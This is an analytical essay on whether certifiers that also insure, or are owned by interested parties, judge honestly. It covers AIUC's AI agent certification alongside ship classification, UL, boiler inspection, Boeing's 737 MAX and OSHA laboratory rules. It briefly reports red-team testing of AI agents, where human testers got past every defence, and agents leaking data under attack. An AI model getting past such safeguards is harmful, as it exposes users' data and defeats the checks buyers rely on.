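This company would rarely turn a client away because of the profit share alone. It earns a $100,000 fee and, before claims, $28,000 in profit share from each additional developer it certifies. Ignoring the cost of the tests, it gains by certifying a client unless that client adds more than $640,000 to expected claims, which is over three times the premium.

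Kvist gave a better reason for caution: after large losses, insurers would stop working with AIUC and it would go out of business. In the example, the company earns $6 million in a good year. If one bad client raised the chance of losing a year's income by just over two percentage points, the company would be better off refusing that client. So the discipline comes mainly from the insurers' ability to leave, which makes AIUC more like Moody's than Kvist suggests, since both depend on keeping other people's trust. But AIUC has to keep the trust of a few professional firms that see every claim and lose their own money, and they are a stricter audience than the thousands of investors who relied on bond ratings, provided that the claims come in.

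### Do losses arrive in time to teach anyone?

Insurers normally learn from past claims, but AI agents have produced few. Dattani said a product based on historical data would suit the AI of several years ago. He cited a study by the accounting firm EY in which large companies reported AI losses of around $1 million each, and added that smaller companies lose thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Many of them absorb the loss, so insurers never hear of it.

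AIUC uses its own tests in place of a claims history. An insurer can take the rate at which an agent leaks data under attack, estimate the cost of a leak from its experience of other data leaks, and use both numbers to price a policy. This is a sensible way to start a market, but it means that the certificate and the premium depend on the same tests. If AIUC overlooks a type of attack, the agent gets a certificate it doesn't deserve and a policy that is too cheap, and no one will discover either mistake until there is a claim.

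Attackers also adapt. Nathan Labenz, who conducted the interview and is an investor in AIUC, described a study in which human testers got past every defence they tried, including defences that stopped a fixed list of known attacks. Kvist agreed that there is no single answer to when to stop testing. In practice, he said, that depends on how much assurance the market will pay for. Quarterly tests help because AIUC can add new attacks to them, but a developer may change its agent many times between tests.

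Even from honest claims data, an insurer would learn slowly. Suppose it covers 50 agents and assumes that each has a 1 per cent chance a year of a serious loss, independent of the others. If it is right, it has a 61 per cent chance of a year without a serious loss. If the true risk is 3 per cent, it still has a 22 per cent chance of one. For rarer disasters, it could take decades to discover such an error. AIG, the American insurer, bore far more risk than any managing general agent when it sold protection on mortgage securities. It collected premiums for years before the losses came, and in September 2008 it needed a government rescue.

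Kvist's plan takes some account of this. AIUC would start with agents that might cause losses of millions or tens of millions of dollars, where small incidents are common, and move up to risks in the billions as insurers gained confidence. The premise is most plausible for the smaller risks. A customer-service agent that invents refunds will produce complaints within weeks. But a good record on refunds is weak evidence that the same certifier can recognise an agent that might shut down a hospital network.

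### Which harms lead to claims?

An insurance policy gives its seller a reason to prevent only the harms that lead to a payout. AIUC says its policies cover up to $50 million in losses, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. Neely describes a $20 coding agent that can cause $200 million in damage. With a $50 million limit, the insurers would pay for a quarter of that damage and have no direct stake in the rest.

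Some harms never become insurance claims. AIUC-1 includes checks on whether an agent helps people with cyberattacks, which Kvist said might seem excessive to many companies that buy agents. AIUC added such items because one bad incident could set back the whole industry. That is a good reason, but it has little to do with insurance, since victims of an attack will seldom know which agent the attacker used and may have no right to sue its developer. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some requirements in the safety and society parts of the standard. The society part is therefore weak, because little insurance money is at stake and it requires less testing.

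*AI Insurance Is Expensive* (Levine, 2025) points out that if AI wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to sue. Kvist accepts that private insurers cannot carry the largest risks and takes the American nuclear industry as his model. Plant operators must buy insurance, but the law caps their liability, which he puts at about $15 billion, and the government backs losses above the cap. He values the arrangement because it gives private insurers a reason to inspect the plants. That reason holds for accidents below the cap, but a safety measure that only reduced the chance of a much larger disaster would save the insurers almost nothing.

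### Can the insurer avoid paying?

Most existing insurance policies do not mention AI, a serious fault that AIUC's policies address. Rosanes (2026) warns in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that conventional policies were not built for AI agents and that disputes over them may already be developing. Dattani compared this with the early 2000s, when insurers and their customers spent years in court over whether old policies covered computer failures. A policy that names hallucinations and data leaks leaves less room for such disputes.

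But Dattani also said that AIUC expects to write and structure the insurance products itself. It would then influence both the tests and the exclusions. If tests showed that agents often failed in a certain way, AIUC could either require a fix or exclude that failure from the policy. Excluding it is cheaper for the insurer but does nothing for the people the agent harms. If AIUC certifies that an agent resists a certain attack and the insurers refuse to cover losses from that attack, buyers should take this as a warning sign that the insurers may doubt the certificate.

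If a developer such as ElevenLabs submits one version of an agent for testing and its customer runs a later version with an extra tool, the insurer may argue that the policy covers only the version AIUC tested. Zeltser advises buyers to find out exactly which agent, tools, model versions and data flows an audit examined, and the same list would be worth checking against the policy.

To reduce disputes, Dattani proposes a parametric trigger, a fixed payment due when a defined event occurs. The policy might pay $1 million whenever an agent behaves outside agreed bounds, with no need to prove the size of the loss in court. This would make it much harder for an insurer to delay payment. But someone still has to decide whether the agent went out of bounds, and it should not be a company whose income rises with underwriting profit.

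### Armilla and the performance warranty

Armilla, a start-up and Lloyd's coverholder, similarly both assesses AI systems and sells insurance for them. Being a coverholder doesn't make the first premise any stronger for Armilla than for AIUC, but the kind of promise differs. GARP, an association of risk professionals, describes a product that Lloyd's developed with Armilla as a warranty, which covers AI that underperforms.

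A performance warranty pays out based on the same thing the assessor measured. Suppose an assessor measures a chatbot's accuracy at 95 per cent, and the warranty pays if accuracy falls below 90. If the true figure was 88 all along, a claim will follow as soon as anyone measures again. An assessor who shares in the losses therefore has a reason not to exaggerate, and learns of a mistake in months. A liability policy works less directly, because an overrated agent leads to no claim until it harms somebody who then demands compensation.

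The weakness of the warranty is that accuracy does not measure harm. A medical chatbot could stay at 95 per cent accuracy for years and never trigger the warranty, even if the other 5 per cent of its answers included dangerous advice. The assessor also has some reason to set the promised level low, because that makes a claim less likely, but a developer that wants an impressive number to show its customers will resist.

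### Do insurers make the world safer?

The founders cite a long history of insurers acting as private regulators, from Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company of 1752 to the insurer-funded laboratory that tested electrical goods. The best-known scholarly case for this view is *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), in which the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers can often regulate better than the government. An insurer learns what causes losses from thousands of policyholders' claims, and it loses money when it misjudges a risk. It can charge careless customers more, refuse the worst, inspect premises and write safety codes. Competition also gives it a reason to drop requirements that cost more than they save. Dattani makes the same point about AI, saying that insurers want developers to grow because growth brings premiums, and so will avoid needlessly strict rules.

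Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz reply in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers do much less to reduce risk than the theory predicts, partly because safety research is expensive and easy to copy. If an insurer discovers how to prevent a loss, its rivals will soon recommend the same measure, and the customer it helped can buy next year's policy elsewhere. Insurers also have cheaper ways to protect themselves, such as raising the price, lowering the limit or excluding the risk. Nor do they need risks to fall in the long run, because people buy more insurance when they have more to fear.

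In AIUC's case, this objection partly supports combining certification and insurance. AIUC-1 is public, so a rival insurer could copy its requirements. An insurer that earned only premiums would therefore have little reason to pay for the next version or for thousands of tests every quarter. AIUC can afford them because developers also pay it a certification fee, but it loses that fee whenever it turns a developer away.

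In a 2025 paper on regulation by insurance, Trout tries to work out when each side is right, using frontier AI as a test case. He argues that insurance is most likely to reduce harm where firms underestimate rare disasters or could never pay for them, because the insurer then adds caution that the firm lacks. Frontier developers fit that description, but Trout does not expect the ordinary insurance market to reduce harm on its own. One remedy he considers is a legal duty to insure against catastrophic rather than routine risks, perhaps through a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its policyholders. A mutual of AI developers would bear its members' losses far more fully than a managing general agent does, but it would also belong to the companies whose safety it had to judge.

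## What happened when underwriters and shipowners ran ship classification?

Marine insurers set up their own certifier more than 250 years ago. The phrase "skin in the game" fits them better than it fits AIUC, because an underwriter at Lloyd's of London paid claims out of his own fortune. Shipowners who disliked the insurers' ratings later started a rival certifier, and for more than thirty years the two groups rated many of the same ships.

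### What a classification society does

A classification society writes rules for ships' hulls and machinery, inspects ships against those rules, and certifies those that meet them as "in class". *Reino de España v. American Bureau of Shipping* (Livingston, 2012), a US appeal court opinion, describes the usual five-year cycle at the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS). Surveyors visit every year and do a fuller survey halfway through the cycle. In the fifth year they go inside the tanks, look for corrosion and cracks, and measure the thickness of the steel with ultrasound. If they find bad steel, the owner must repair it before ABS will renew the certificate.

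Insurers use a ship's class to decide whether to cover it and at what price. Many flag states (the countries where ships are registered) authorise a classification society to check ships against international safety and pollution treaties and to issue "statutory" certificates on their behalf. The same society typically does the class and statutory surveys at the same time, and the shipowner pays.

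### The Green Book and the Red Book

An underwriter pricing a voyage in eighteenth-century London had to examine the ship himself or trust second-hand reports. In 1760 a group at Edward Lloyd's coffee house founded a society to collect information about ships for subscribers, according to the University of Oxford's *The “A1” Reputation of the Lloyd’s Register of Shipping*. The society graded hulls by letter and equipment by number, and Royal Museums Greenwich's *Lloyd's Register Of Shipping* dates the first "A1", the top grade, to about 1775. A committee of 11 men, almost all underwriters, ran the register, called the Green Book after its cover.

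Shipowners had several complaints. The Green Book was secret, and the society fined subscribers who showed it to outsiders, so an owner might not know the grade that determined his premium. According to AIM25, a catalogue of London archives, a ship could hold the highest class only for a limited time, however well its owner maintained it. In 1797 the committee allowed London-built ships 13 years in the first class and identical ships from other British ports only eight, although those ports built more than 40 per cent of that year's new ships.

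The age limit is what one might expect from a certifier that insurers control. If the committee marked down a sound old ship, its owner paid a higher premium or lost cargoes, while the underwriters lost little. Northgate's owner could profit from the same kind of wrongful failure in the earlier example. The underwriters' profits don't explain the preference for London as well, since an insurer gains nothing from misjudging a good ship built in Whitby. The committee may have preferred London ships because it trusted the yards it knew.

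In 1799 the Society of Merchants, Shipowners and Underwriters began publishing its own register, the Red Book. In the preface, it complained that the older society had changed its rules "without consulting the Subscribers at large". In 1800 the Red Book had 125 subscribers and the Green Book 233, but a year later the Red Book listed more ships. Neither society charged for a listing, so neither had the client-pays problem. Most ships appeared in both books, so comparing their grades would directly test whether the shipowners' register was more lenient.

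The rivalry damaged both registers. Critics said that standards varied from port to port and that neither society supervised its surveyors properly. The underwriters lost an average of £500 a year for 20 years. By 1833 the Green Book had 163 subscribers and the Red Book 75, a third fewer in total than in 1800. The University of Oxford case study concludes that competition made classification less accurate. The subscription figures are weak evidence of that, because they measure customers' confidence rather than accuracy, and the underwriters had also raised their price from eight guineas to ten in 1829. But they show that customers increasingly went without either book, even though they could choose between one run by insurers and one run by shipowners.

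The two sides merged in 1834 to form what became Lloyd's Register. Eight merchants, eight underwriters and eight shipowners sat on its committee, so any one group needed at least five votes from the others to win a majority. The merchants were a useful third party because they wanted cheap transport but lost their cargo if a ship sank. The new register attracted 721 subscribers, three times as many as the old books had together, partly because most now paid only three guineas.

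The society also changed its surveyors' terms of employment. It paid those in the ports £150 to £200 a year, when skilled workers in the city earned about £50, presumably to make bribes less tempting. It barred surveyors from investing in any ship they inspected, and often moved them between ports so that they would not become too friendly with local shipbuilders. These changes make it hard to say how much of the register's recovery was due to the balanced committee.

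Still, the committee did act against shipowners' interests. In 1874 it made a minimum freeboard compulsory, which limited how heavily owners could load their ships. When the society suspended one steamer's class, the owners sued and lost. The judge said the society's chief duty was "not to shipowners, but to the public".

### Insurers found other societies

Insurers also founded two of Lloyd's Register's main competitors. According to Bureau Veritas' *Our history*, storms in Europe in the winter of 1821 wrecked about 2,000 ships and ruined most of their insurers. Two underwriters and an insurance broker founded Bureau Veritas in Antwerp in 1828 to tell underwriters what premiums others were charging. In *Our profile*, the company's marine division still says that ship classification "originated to protect the interests of marine insurers".

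Norway's mutual marine insurance clubs founded Det Norske Veritas, now DNV, in 1864 so that they would all grade ships by the same rules. The clubs' members were shipowners who insured one another, much like the mutual of AI developers that Trout considers. A member of such a club wants surveyors to be strict with other members' ships, because he helps pay for their wrecks, but lenient with his own. A single society with one set of rules makes it harder for him to get both.

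### Who owns the societies now?

Insurers no longer own the main societies. Lloyd's Register belongs to a British charity and DNV to a Norwegian foundation, a form of ownership that might also suit AI evaluators. ABS is a not-for-profit corporation with members instead of shareholders. All three still need fees from shipowners.

Anyone can buy shares in Bureau Veritas on the stock exchange. Its best-known investor, the French holding company Wendel, sold 6.7 per cent of the company for €750 million in March 2025 (Wendel, 2025). Wendel still held 15 per cent at the end of the year, according to the French investment site Altaprofits (2026). Bureau Veritas' *Ownership structure & method at June 30, 2026* (2026) explains that shares registered in the same name for at least two years carry double votes, so a shareholder's portion of the votes can exceed its stake. If Wendel had double votes on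 all its shares and nobody else had any, its 15 per cent stake would carry 26 per cent of the votes. Wendel is mainly an investment company, not a shipowner, but the example shows why a buyer of certificates should ask about votes as well as shares.

Several societies also sell advice, which creates a self-review threat if they then certify ships that follow it. ABS tries to limit this with a ring-fence, the legal and managerial separation of a certifier from the rest of its group. The not-for-profit parent classes ships, and a for-profit subsidiary does the consulting. The parent still owns the subsidiary, so ABS as a whole has an interest in the consulting profits.

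### The Erika

In December 1999 the tanker Erika broke up in the Bay of Biscay with 30,884 tonnes of heavy fuel oil on board. The oil polluted several hundred kilometres of French coast. The ship was 24 years old, and the Italian society RINA had classed it.

Experts appointed by the French courts blamed severe corrosion in the ballast tanks, which hold seawater to keep a ship stable. According to ITIC, an insurer of shipping professionals, they concluded that RINA should have been able to detect the corrosion in its 1999 surveys. IOPC Funds, the international bodies that compensate victims of oil spills, record that the courts found RINA criminally liable for causing pollution, along with the shipowner's representative, the president of the ship's management company, and the oil company Total. France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, upheld these convictions in 2012. RINA paid €35.8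 million of about €500 million in damages, or roughly 7 per cent.

Total had chartered the ship and inspected it under its own vetting procedure. The CML-CMI Database, a collection of maritime court decisions, reports the finding that a proper inspection would have shown the Erika to be unfit for the Atlantic in stormy weather. So Total also missed the danger, even though it was about to entrust its cargo to the ship. But Total may have had less at stake than a shipowner, because an international convention directs most claims for oil pollution at the shipowner. The appeal court accepted that this convention protected Total from civil claims, and the Cour de cassation overturned that part of the ruling only in 2012, nearly 13 years after the wreck.

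### The Prestige

ABS had classed the tanker Prestige since its launch in 1976. In May 2001 ABS surveyors finished a special survey of the ship in China, and ABS renewed its certificate for five years. Another surveyor approved the ship in May 2002. That November its structure failed, and it sank 140 miles off Spain.

Spain sued ABS for more than $1 billion, alleging "principally that ABS was reckless" in classing the ship as fit to carry fuel, according to the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Reino De Espana v. Bureau of Shipping, et al* (2010). Much of Spain's case concerned what ABS had known after the Erika. In February 2000 ABS had proposed that the leading societies immediately adopt stricter rules for old tankers. The proposals included annual inspections of ballast tanks, a second surveyor at the larger surveys, and a computer analysis of metal fatigue. The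 other societies rejected, weakened or postponed them, and ABS introduced none of them on its own. ABS also announced a review of the survey records of its 900 ships that were more than 20 years old, but never carried it out "in any meaningful way", as Livingston puts it.

Spain also complained that ABS had:

- kept its surveyors in the dark about fatigue analyses of two tankers built to essentially the same plans as the Prestige;
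- renewed the certificate in 2001 after its headquarters had seen only a summary of the steel measurements;
- ignored a fax in August 2002 in which the ship's captain allegedly warned of serious structural problems.

The appeal court ruled for ABS in 2012 because Spain did not have enough evidence of recklessness. It noted that the proposed tank inspections would not have covered the tank where Spain said the failure began, since that tank could carry either cargo or ballast. It also accepted that ships of the same design can wear differently depending on cargo, routes and water temperature. It did not decide whether a classification society owes any duty to a country whose coast it might help to protect. According to ITIC, Spain did not appeal, so the American case is over.

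The case also shows a drawback of ring-fencing. ABS's consulting subsidiary, not its surveyors, had done the fatigue analyses. Spain said, and ABS did not dispute, that senior ABS staff had reviewed the results, so the separation was not the main obstacle to using them. The staff had decided that an analysis of one ship revealed too little about another. But the captain's fax was addressed to the subsidiary, and there was no evidence that it ever reached the parent. The court refused to treat the parent as having known what the subsidiary knew. Separation can therefore protect surveyors from commercial pressure but also keep warnings from them, and it can protect the parent in court when that happens.

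France brought its own case against ABS in 2010. ABS replied that it shared the legal immunity of the Bahamas, the Prestige's flag state. The CML-CMI Database reports that the Cour de cassation rejected this argument because a society can claim such immunity for certificates it issues on a state's behalf, but not for classification work under its contract with a shipowner. In February 2025, a court in Bordeaux ruled that France had sued too late, more than six years after the accident. IOPC Funds (2025) reports that France has appealed, as has the fund that compensated victims and brought a similar claim.

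RINA also claimed immunity after the ferry Al-Salam Boccaccio 98 sank in the Red Sea in 2006, killing more than 1,000 people. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that survivors and victims' families could sue it in Italy, according to Agence Europe. These rulings make it easier to bring a society to court, but they do not establish wrongdoing. A judgment that may come 20 years later also does little to deter a surveyor from passing a ship that should fail.

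### Was ownership to blame?

The claims against RINA over the Erika and ABS over the Prestige concerned poor surveys and weak rules, not whether the societies' owners profited from approving the ships. The company that managed the Erika was responsible for obtaining its class, and the owner of the Prestige paid ABS. If ownership of the societies had been the main cause of the alleged failures, ABS's not-for-profit status should have helped prevent them. But even a society without shareholders loses income when a shipowner moves to another society.

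The client-pays problem could also explain why ABS waited for the other societies after the Erika. If ABS alone had required fatigue analyses, its customers would have had to pay for work its competitors didn't require, and some would probably have left. This is an inference, because the court considered whether ABS had been reckless, not why it had waited. ABS's subsidiary sold the analyses, but that doesn't explain the delay, since it gave ABS a commercial reason to want the rule.

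Incompetence is another possible explanation. A single surveyor may have only a few days to examine huge, dark tanks, and can miss corrosion without trying to please anyone. The second surveyor that ABS proposed would help catch such mistakes, regardless of who owned or paid the society.

The Green Book had almost the opposite faults. Shipowners paid nothing for their listing, underwriters controlled the classifications, and the complaints were about excessive strictness and favouritism. The two tanker cases and the 1790s dispute are too few to prove a general rule, but they fit the prediction that a certifier will be too strict when insurers control it and too lenient when its clients pay it.

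### What EU law forbids

A classification society must have the European Commission's recognition before it can work on behalf of an EU flag state. EUR-Lex's *EU sea safety* summarises the scheme under Regulation 391/2009. The conditions are in Annex I of the regulation, *Minimum criteria for organisations to obtain or to continue to enjoy Community recognition*. Its main rules on independence are these:

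| Subject | What the annex requires | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | Shipowners, shipbuilders and others who make, equip, repair or operate ships commercially may not control a society | Minority stakes, and control by insurers |
| Revenue | A society may not depend substantially on a single company for its revenue | The percentage that counts as substantial |
| Particular ships | A society may not survey a ship if it has business, personal or family links to the owner or operator; the same applies to its surveyors | Which business links count |

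The annex does not mention insurers, so an insurer could own a recognised society outright without breaking the rule on control. This may reflect the belief that insurers want accurate surveys, but the annex would also allow ownership by an insurer that keeps little of the risk. The rule on business links might catch some of these cases, such as when the insurer also owns part of a shipping company. That rule cannot cover every commercial relationship, because a society has a contract with each shipowner it surveys.

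The limit on revenue deals with only part of the client-pays problem. A society with 500 equal clients gets 0.2 per cent of its income from each, so it can afford to lose one. But it would lose a fifth of its income if a reputation for strictness drove away 100 of them.

Other conditions make a society's work easier for outsiders to check. The society must publish its rules and its register of ships, have independent auditors certify its accounts, and submit its quality system to a separate body. It must also let governments and other interested parties help develop its rules, which lets insurers and shipowners contribute without giving them control.

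### Have the rules worked?

The EU also judges societies by results. Under the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 16 June 2009 on criteria to be followed* (2009), one measure is the share of port inspections over three years that led to a ship being detained for reasons related to the society that certified it. The inspectors work for the countries that ships visit, so neither the shipowner nor the society chooses them. Their inspections are a partial back-check, a repeat of a certifier's test by a second party. They are less useful for finding hidden corrosion, since inspectors seldom enter the ballast tanks of a loaded tanker.

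The societies have rules for when a shipowner changes societies, which is when the owner is most likely to look for a lenient certifier. Under an agreement of the International Association of Classification Societies, which the association tightened after the Erika sank, the old society must pass its survey records to the new one. The new society must make sure that the owner has completed any overdue surveys and repairs before it issues a full certificate. This stops an owner from escaping a known defect by changing societies, but not from moving to a society that is less likely to find the next defect, or to one outside the association.

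Large oil spills from tankers have become much rarer since the 1990s. It is unclear how much stricter rules for classification societies contributed, because governments also phased out single-hull tankers like the Erika and the Prestige. The rules on changing class would not have saved the Prestige, which stayed with ABS for its whole working life.

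## What happened when insurers or manufacturers had a hand in product testing?

American fire insurers helped set up a laboratory for electrical goods because they were insuring things they could not judge. Underwriters at Lloyd's set up a ship register for much the same reason. Manufacturers have also been involved in testing. At Boeing, employees approved parts of their own company's aircraft on behalf of the US aviation regulator.

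### Underwriters Laboratories

William Henry Merrill inspected the electrical installations at Chicago's 1893 world's fair, when electric lights and wiring were a new cause of fires. He opened a testing laboratory above a fire insurance patrol station. According to the company history *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*, the equipment cost $350, and the Chicago Board of Fire Underwriters and the Western Insurance Association supported the work. Merrill signed the first test report in March 1894.

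AIUC's founders cite this laboratory as a precedent, but the fire insurers that backed it had a different stake in its results. They insured buildings, so one of them could have to pay for a warehouse burned down by a faulty cable, and they earned no premiums from the cable's maker. AIUC, by contrast, earns its insurance income from the developers it certifies. The fire insurers also shared the laboratory's cost, which eased the problem, described by Abraham and Schwarcz, that rivals can copy a single insurer's safety research for free.

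Manufacturers' fees later replaced the insurers' subsidies, which introduced the client-pays problem. Today there are three UL organisations. UL Research Institutes, a non-profit that studies safety, controls a second non-profit, UL Standards & Engagement, which writes standards. That body in turn controls UL Solutions, a company on the New York Stock Exchange that tests and certifies products. In March 2026 the standards body owned about 62 per cent of UL Solutions. Its shares carry ten votes each, which gave it about 94 per cent of the votes, according to the share counts in the company's *Proxy Statement*. It chose four of the 12 directors nominated that spring.

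This structure prevents a manufacturer from buying control of the certifier on the stock market, but it also makes the non-profits richer when the certifier's shares rise. UL Standards & Engagement (2024) announced that it had raised $1.03 billion for standards, public advocacy and safety research when UL Solutions went public. In December 2025 it sold another 14.4 million shares for about $1.09 billion, based on the net price in UL Solutions' *Prospectus Supplement* (2025). secwatch.observer's *UL Solutions to acquire Worldly Holdings for $350M* (2026) reports a further sale of $130 million in November 2026. A standard that requires more tests could raise the revenue of UL Solutions, whose shares fund the standards body. Committees drawn from industry, government and consumer groups vote on UL's standards, which makes it harder for the owner to write them for profit.

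### FM Approvals

FM Approvals still belongs to FM, a mutual insurer of factories and other commercial property. FM traces its origins to 1835, when Zachariah Allen, a Rhode Island mill owner, made his mill safer but his insurer refused to lower the premium, so he and other mill owners began to insure one another. Manufacturers now pay FM Approvals to test sprinklers, fire doors, roofing and similar products, and FM's engineers recommend approved products to policyholders.

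FM has little reason to approve a bad sprinkler, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the manufacturer pays $50,000 for approval and FM's policyholders install the sprinkler in 200 factories. If the sprinkler raises the expected fire loss at each factory by $1,000 a year, FM can expect $200,000 in extra claims every year, four times the one-time approval fee.

FM's ownership also gives it a reason not to be too strict. The policyholders who own FM both pay for sprinklers and share the cost of fires. The committee behind the Green Book, by contrast, could mark down a sound ship at the shipowner's expense. FM's arrangement is less reassuring when a policyholder makes sprinklers, since that policyholder has an interest in its own product passing and its competitors' products failing.

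### Boiler inspection

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began selling inspection and insurance together in 1866, but around 1900 hundreds of steam boilers still exploded in the United States every year. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state adopted boiler rules two years later, and in 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a code that most states eventually wrote into law.

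Under the code, ASME's committees write the requirements, and the manufacturer designs and builds the boiler. An "authorised inspector" checks the manufacturer's records, examines the boiler during construction, watches the pressure test and signs a report. The manufacturer can apply the ASME mark only after the inspector has signed. The inspector may work for an insurer or a government, but generally not for the manufacturer. A separate body, the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, examines and commissions inspectors. Its members are the chief boiler inspectors of US states and cities and Canadian provinces.

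Insurers have the strongest reason to inspect a boiler carefully once it is in use. Many states accept an inspection by the boiler's insurer in place of one by a state inspector, and the insurer pays if the boiler explodes. The incentive is weaker while the boiler is being built, because the manufacturer chooses and pays the inspection agency, and a different company may insure the finished boiler.

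Many states also require an insurer to tell the chief inspector if it refuses or cancels cover because a boiler is unsafe. Without that duty, the insurer could protect itself by refusing or cancelling cover and leave the people who work beside the boiler in danger. Insurers have no similar duty when they find an AI agent too dangerous to cover.

### Why did the insurers' ties work?

Fires and boiler explosions were common enough for an insurer to notice poor inspection. An insurer that covered 10,000 boilers and expected ten serious failures a year would soon notice if careless inspection doubled that number, because the chance of 20 or more failures in a year through bad luck alone is less than half a per cent. An insurer of 50 AI agents would learn much more slowly. Insurers also combined their loss figures. UL (2019) recounts that members of the National Board of Fire Underwriters were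 dismayed by the figures at their 1922 annual meeting, after years of work to prevent fires.

The insurers also held the risk for a long time. A boiler runs for decades, and a company that renews the policy each year pays for defects its own inspectors missed. FM has the same reason to care about a sprinkler long after approving it. A managing general agent that transfers nearly all the losses to other insurers has much less to lose.

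The boiler codes were public, so a state inspector or a rival insurer could apply the same test and compare results. The test also had a clear result, because a boiler either holds water at a set multiple of its working pressure or leaks. AIUC-1 is public too, but two testers who follow it may try different attacks on an AI agent and reach different conclusions.

Boiler explosions became rarer, but it is hard to measure how much insurers' inspections contributed, because steel and welding improved and states passed laws over the same period. The history at least shows that an insurer can own or employ the inspector for a century without lenient certification becoming the norm.

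### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few specialists to check every part of a new airliner. Its Organization Designation Authorization programme lets a manufacturer's own employees make many of the checks and approvals on the FAA's behalf. At the time of the 737 MAX, a few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees in the company's unit for this work. Because Boeing paid these employees and decided their promotions, they faced a self-interest threat. They also faced a self-review threat, since their colleagues had designed the aircraft.

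The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty readings triggered it on flights in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

In October 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did the FAA's work. It also found that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to judge it properly. In September 2020 the House transportation committee published results from a 2016 internal Boeing survey. Of the delegated employees who responded, 39 per cent had perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting such pressure.

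Boeing carried out the survey before the crashes, so hindsight could not have affected the answers. But it measured employees' perceptions and does not show that pressure changed any decision about MCAS. The committee had more direct evidence from 2012. That year, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation, a delay that Boeing recognised could be catastrophic. Several employees with delegated powers knew of the result, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA.

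Delegation was one cause, but deception also contributed. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that set the training requirements. The group consisted of government employees, which shows that a manufacturer that controls the information can mislead independent examiners too.

Congress kept the programme but changed it in 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee who takes part, these employees may speak to the FAA directly, and managers are forbidden by law to interfere with their work. Boeing moved them under different managers. An expert panel reported in February 2024 that this had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not eliminated them, because managers could still affect salaries and the order of furloughs. Separating staff within a company has this limit whenever the same employer pays both groups.

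### PIP breast implants

The German company TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared. Hundreds of thousands of women received PIP implants. TÜV Rheinland charged a fee for the certification but had no ownership ties to PIP. It belongs to a registered association, not to investors in medical devices.

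According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined PIP's business records or had the implants inspected. A German patient who sued argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was using the wrong silicone. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010.

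The court held that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, but had to act if it saw evidence that a device might not comply. In 2021, a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent. PIP committed the fraud, and announced visits would have been no better at detecting it if TÜV Rheinland had had a different owner. Surprise visits and tests of implants bought from hospitals would have helped, and EU law now requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years.

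### The American rule for laboratories

Many American workplaces can use electrical equipment only if a laboratory recognised by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has certified it. The rule, 29 CFR 1910.7, requires the laboratory to be "completely independent" of the equipment's manufacturers and vendors and of employers who must use tested equipment (eCFR). OSHA (1995) interpreted this to mean that a financially independent laboratory must analyse the evidence and make the decision, but that it could still use a manufacturer's test data.

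For years, OSHA presumed that a laboratory was under pressure if a manufacturer, a vendor, a major user or one of their major owners held more than 2 per cent of it. The laboratory had to present "clear and convincing evidence" that the pressure was minor or did not exist. The hypothetical fund that owns 15 per cent of Northgate and 6 per cent of Calder would probably have failed this test. FM Approvals is a recognised laboratory even though FM's owners include employers and manufacturers, presumably because FM has so many policyholders that none owns a large enough share to trigger this presumption.

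The hardest case involved Wendel, then the controlling shareholder of Bureau Veritas. In 2005 Bureau Veritas bought Curtis-Straus, a recognised laboratory in Massachusetts. OSHA (2011) calculated that Wendel owned 58 per cent of Curtis-Straus and about 11 per cent of Legrand, which makes electrical products, and proposed not to renew the laboratory's recognition.

Curtis-Straus replied that Wendel did not manage the laboratory's daily work, and a director of its immediate parent company said that none of the laboratory's certifications under the programme were for Legrand. Wendel sold its last Legrand shares in June 2013. OSHA (2014) still found that the laboratory was under pressure, because Wendel could change the laboratory's policies and leaders, or sell it. Wendel also had stakes in other manufacturers, including 98 per cent of a maker of bakery ovens, and could buy more at any time.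 OSHA based its finding on the laboratory's position and did not accuse it of passing an unsafe product.

OSHA nevertheless renewed the recognition, on these main conditions:

- Curtis-Straus had to pay an outside monitor, approved by OSHA, to check whether Wendel or a company in which it had a net interest of more than 2 per cent made, sold or used any product or component that the laboratory certified.
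- When a product failed, the monitor had to check whether one of those companies made, sold or used a competing product.
- The laboratory and its immediate parent could not share directors with Wendel, Bureau Veritas or Wendel's other companies.
- The laboratory had to keep its internal firewalls and send the results of its audits to OSHA.

The check on failed products is unusual because it covers an owner who wants a rival's product to fail, as the owner of Tern would. But the monitor examined ownership and did not repeat any tests. It could also rely on the laboratory's own list of clients. Because the laboratory paid the monitor's fees, the monitor might have had the same conflict of interest as a laboratory paid by the clients whose products it tests.

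OSHA had dealt with several simpler cases before, which it compared with Curtis-Straus in the 2014 decision:

| Laboratory | Tie | OSHA's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wyle | A sister division made cabinets for electronics | No testing of equipment that used those cabinets |
| NTS | It might sell design services to manufacturers | No testing for clients that bought such services |
| Intertek | Its parent bought a small maker of test equipment | No testing for any affiliated manufacturer |
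| Electro-Test | Emerson Electric, a large manufacturer, owned it | Renewal refused in 2008 |
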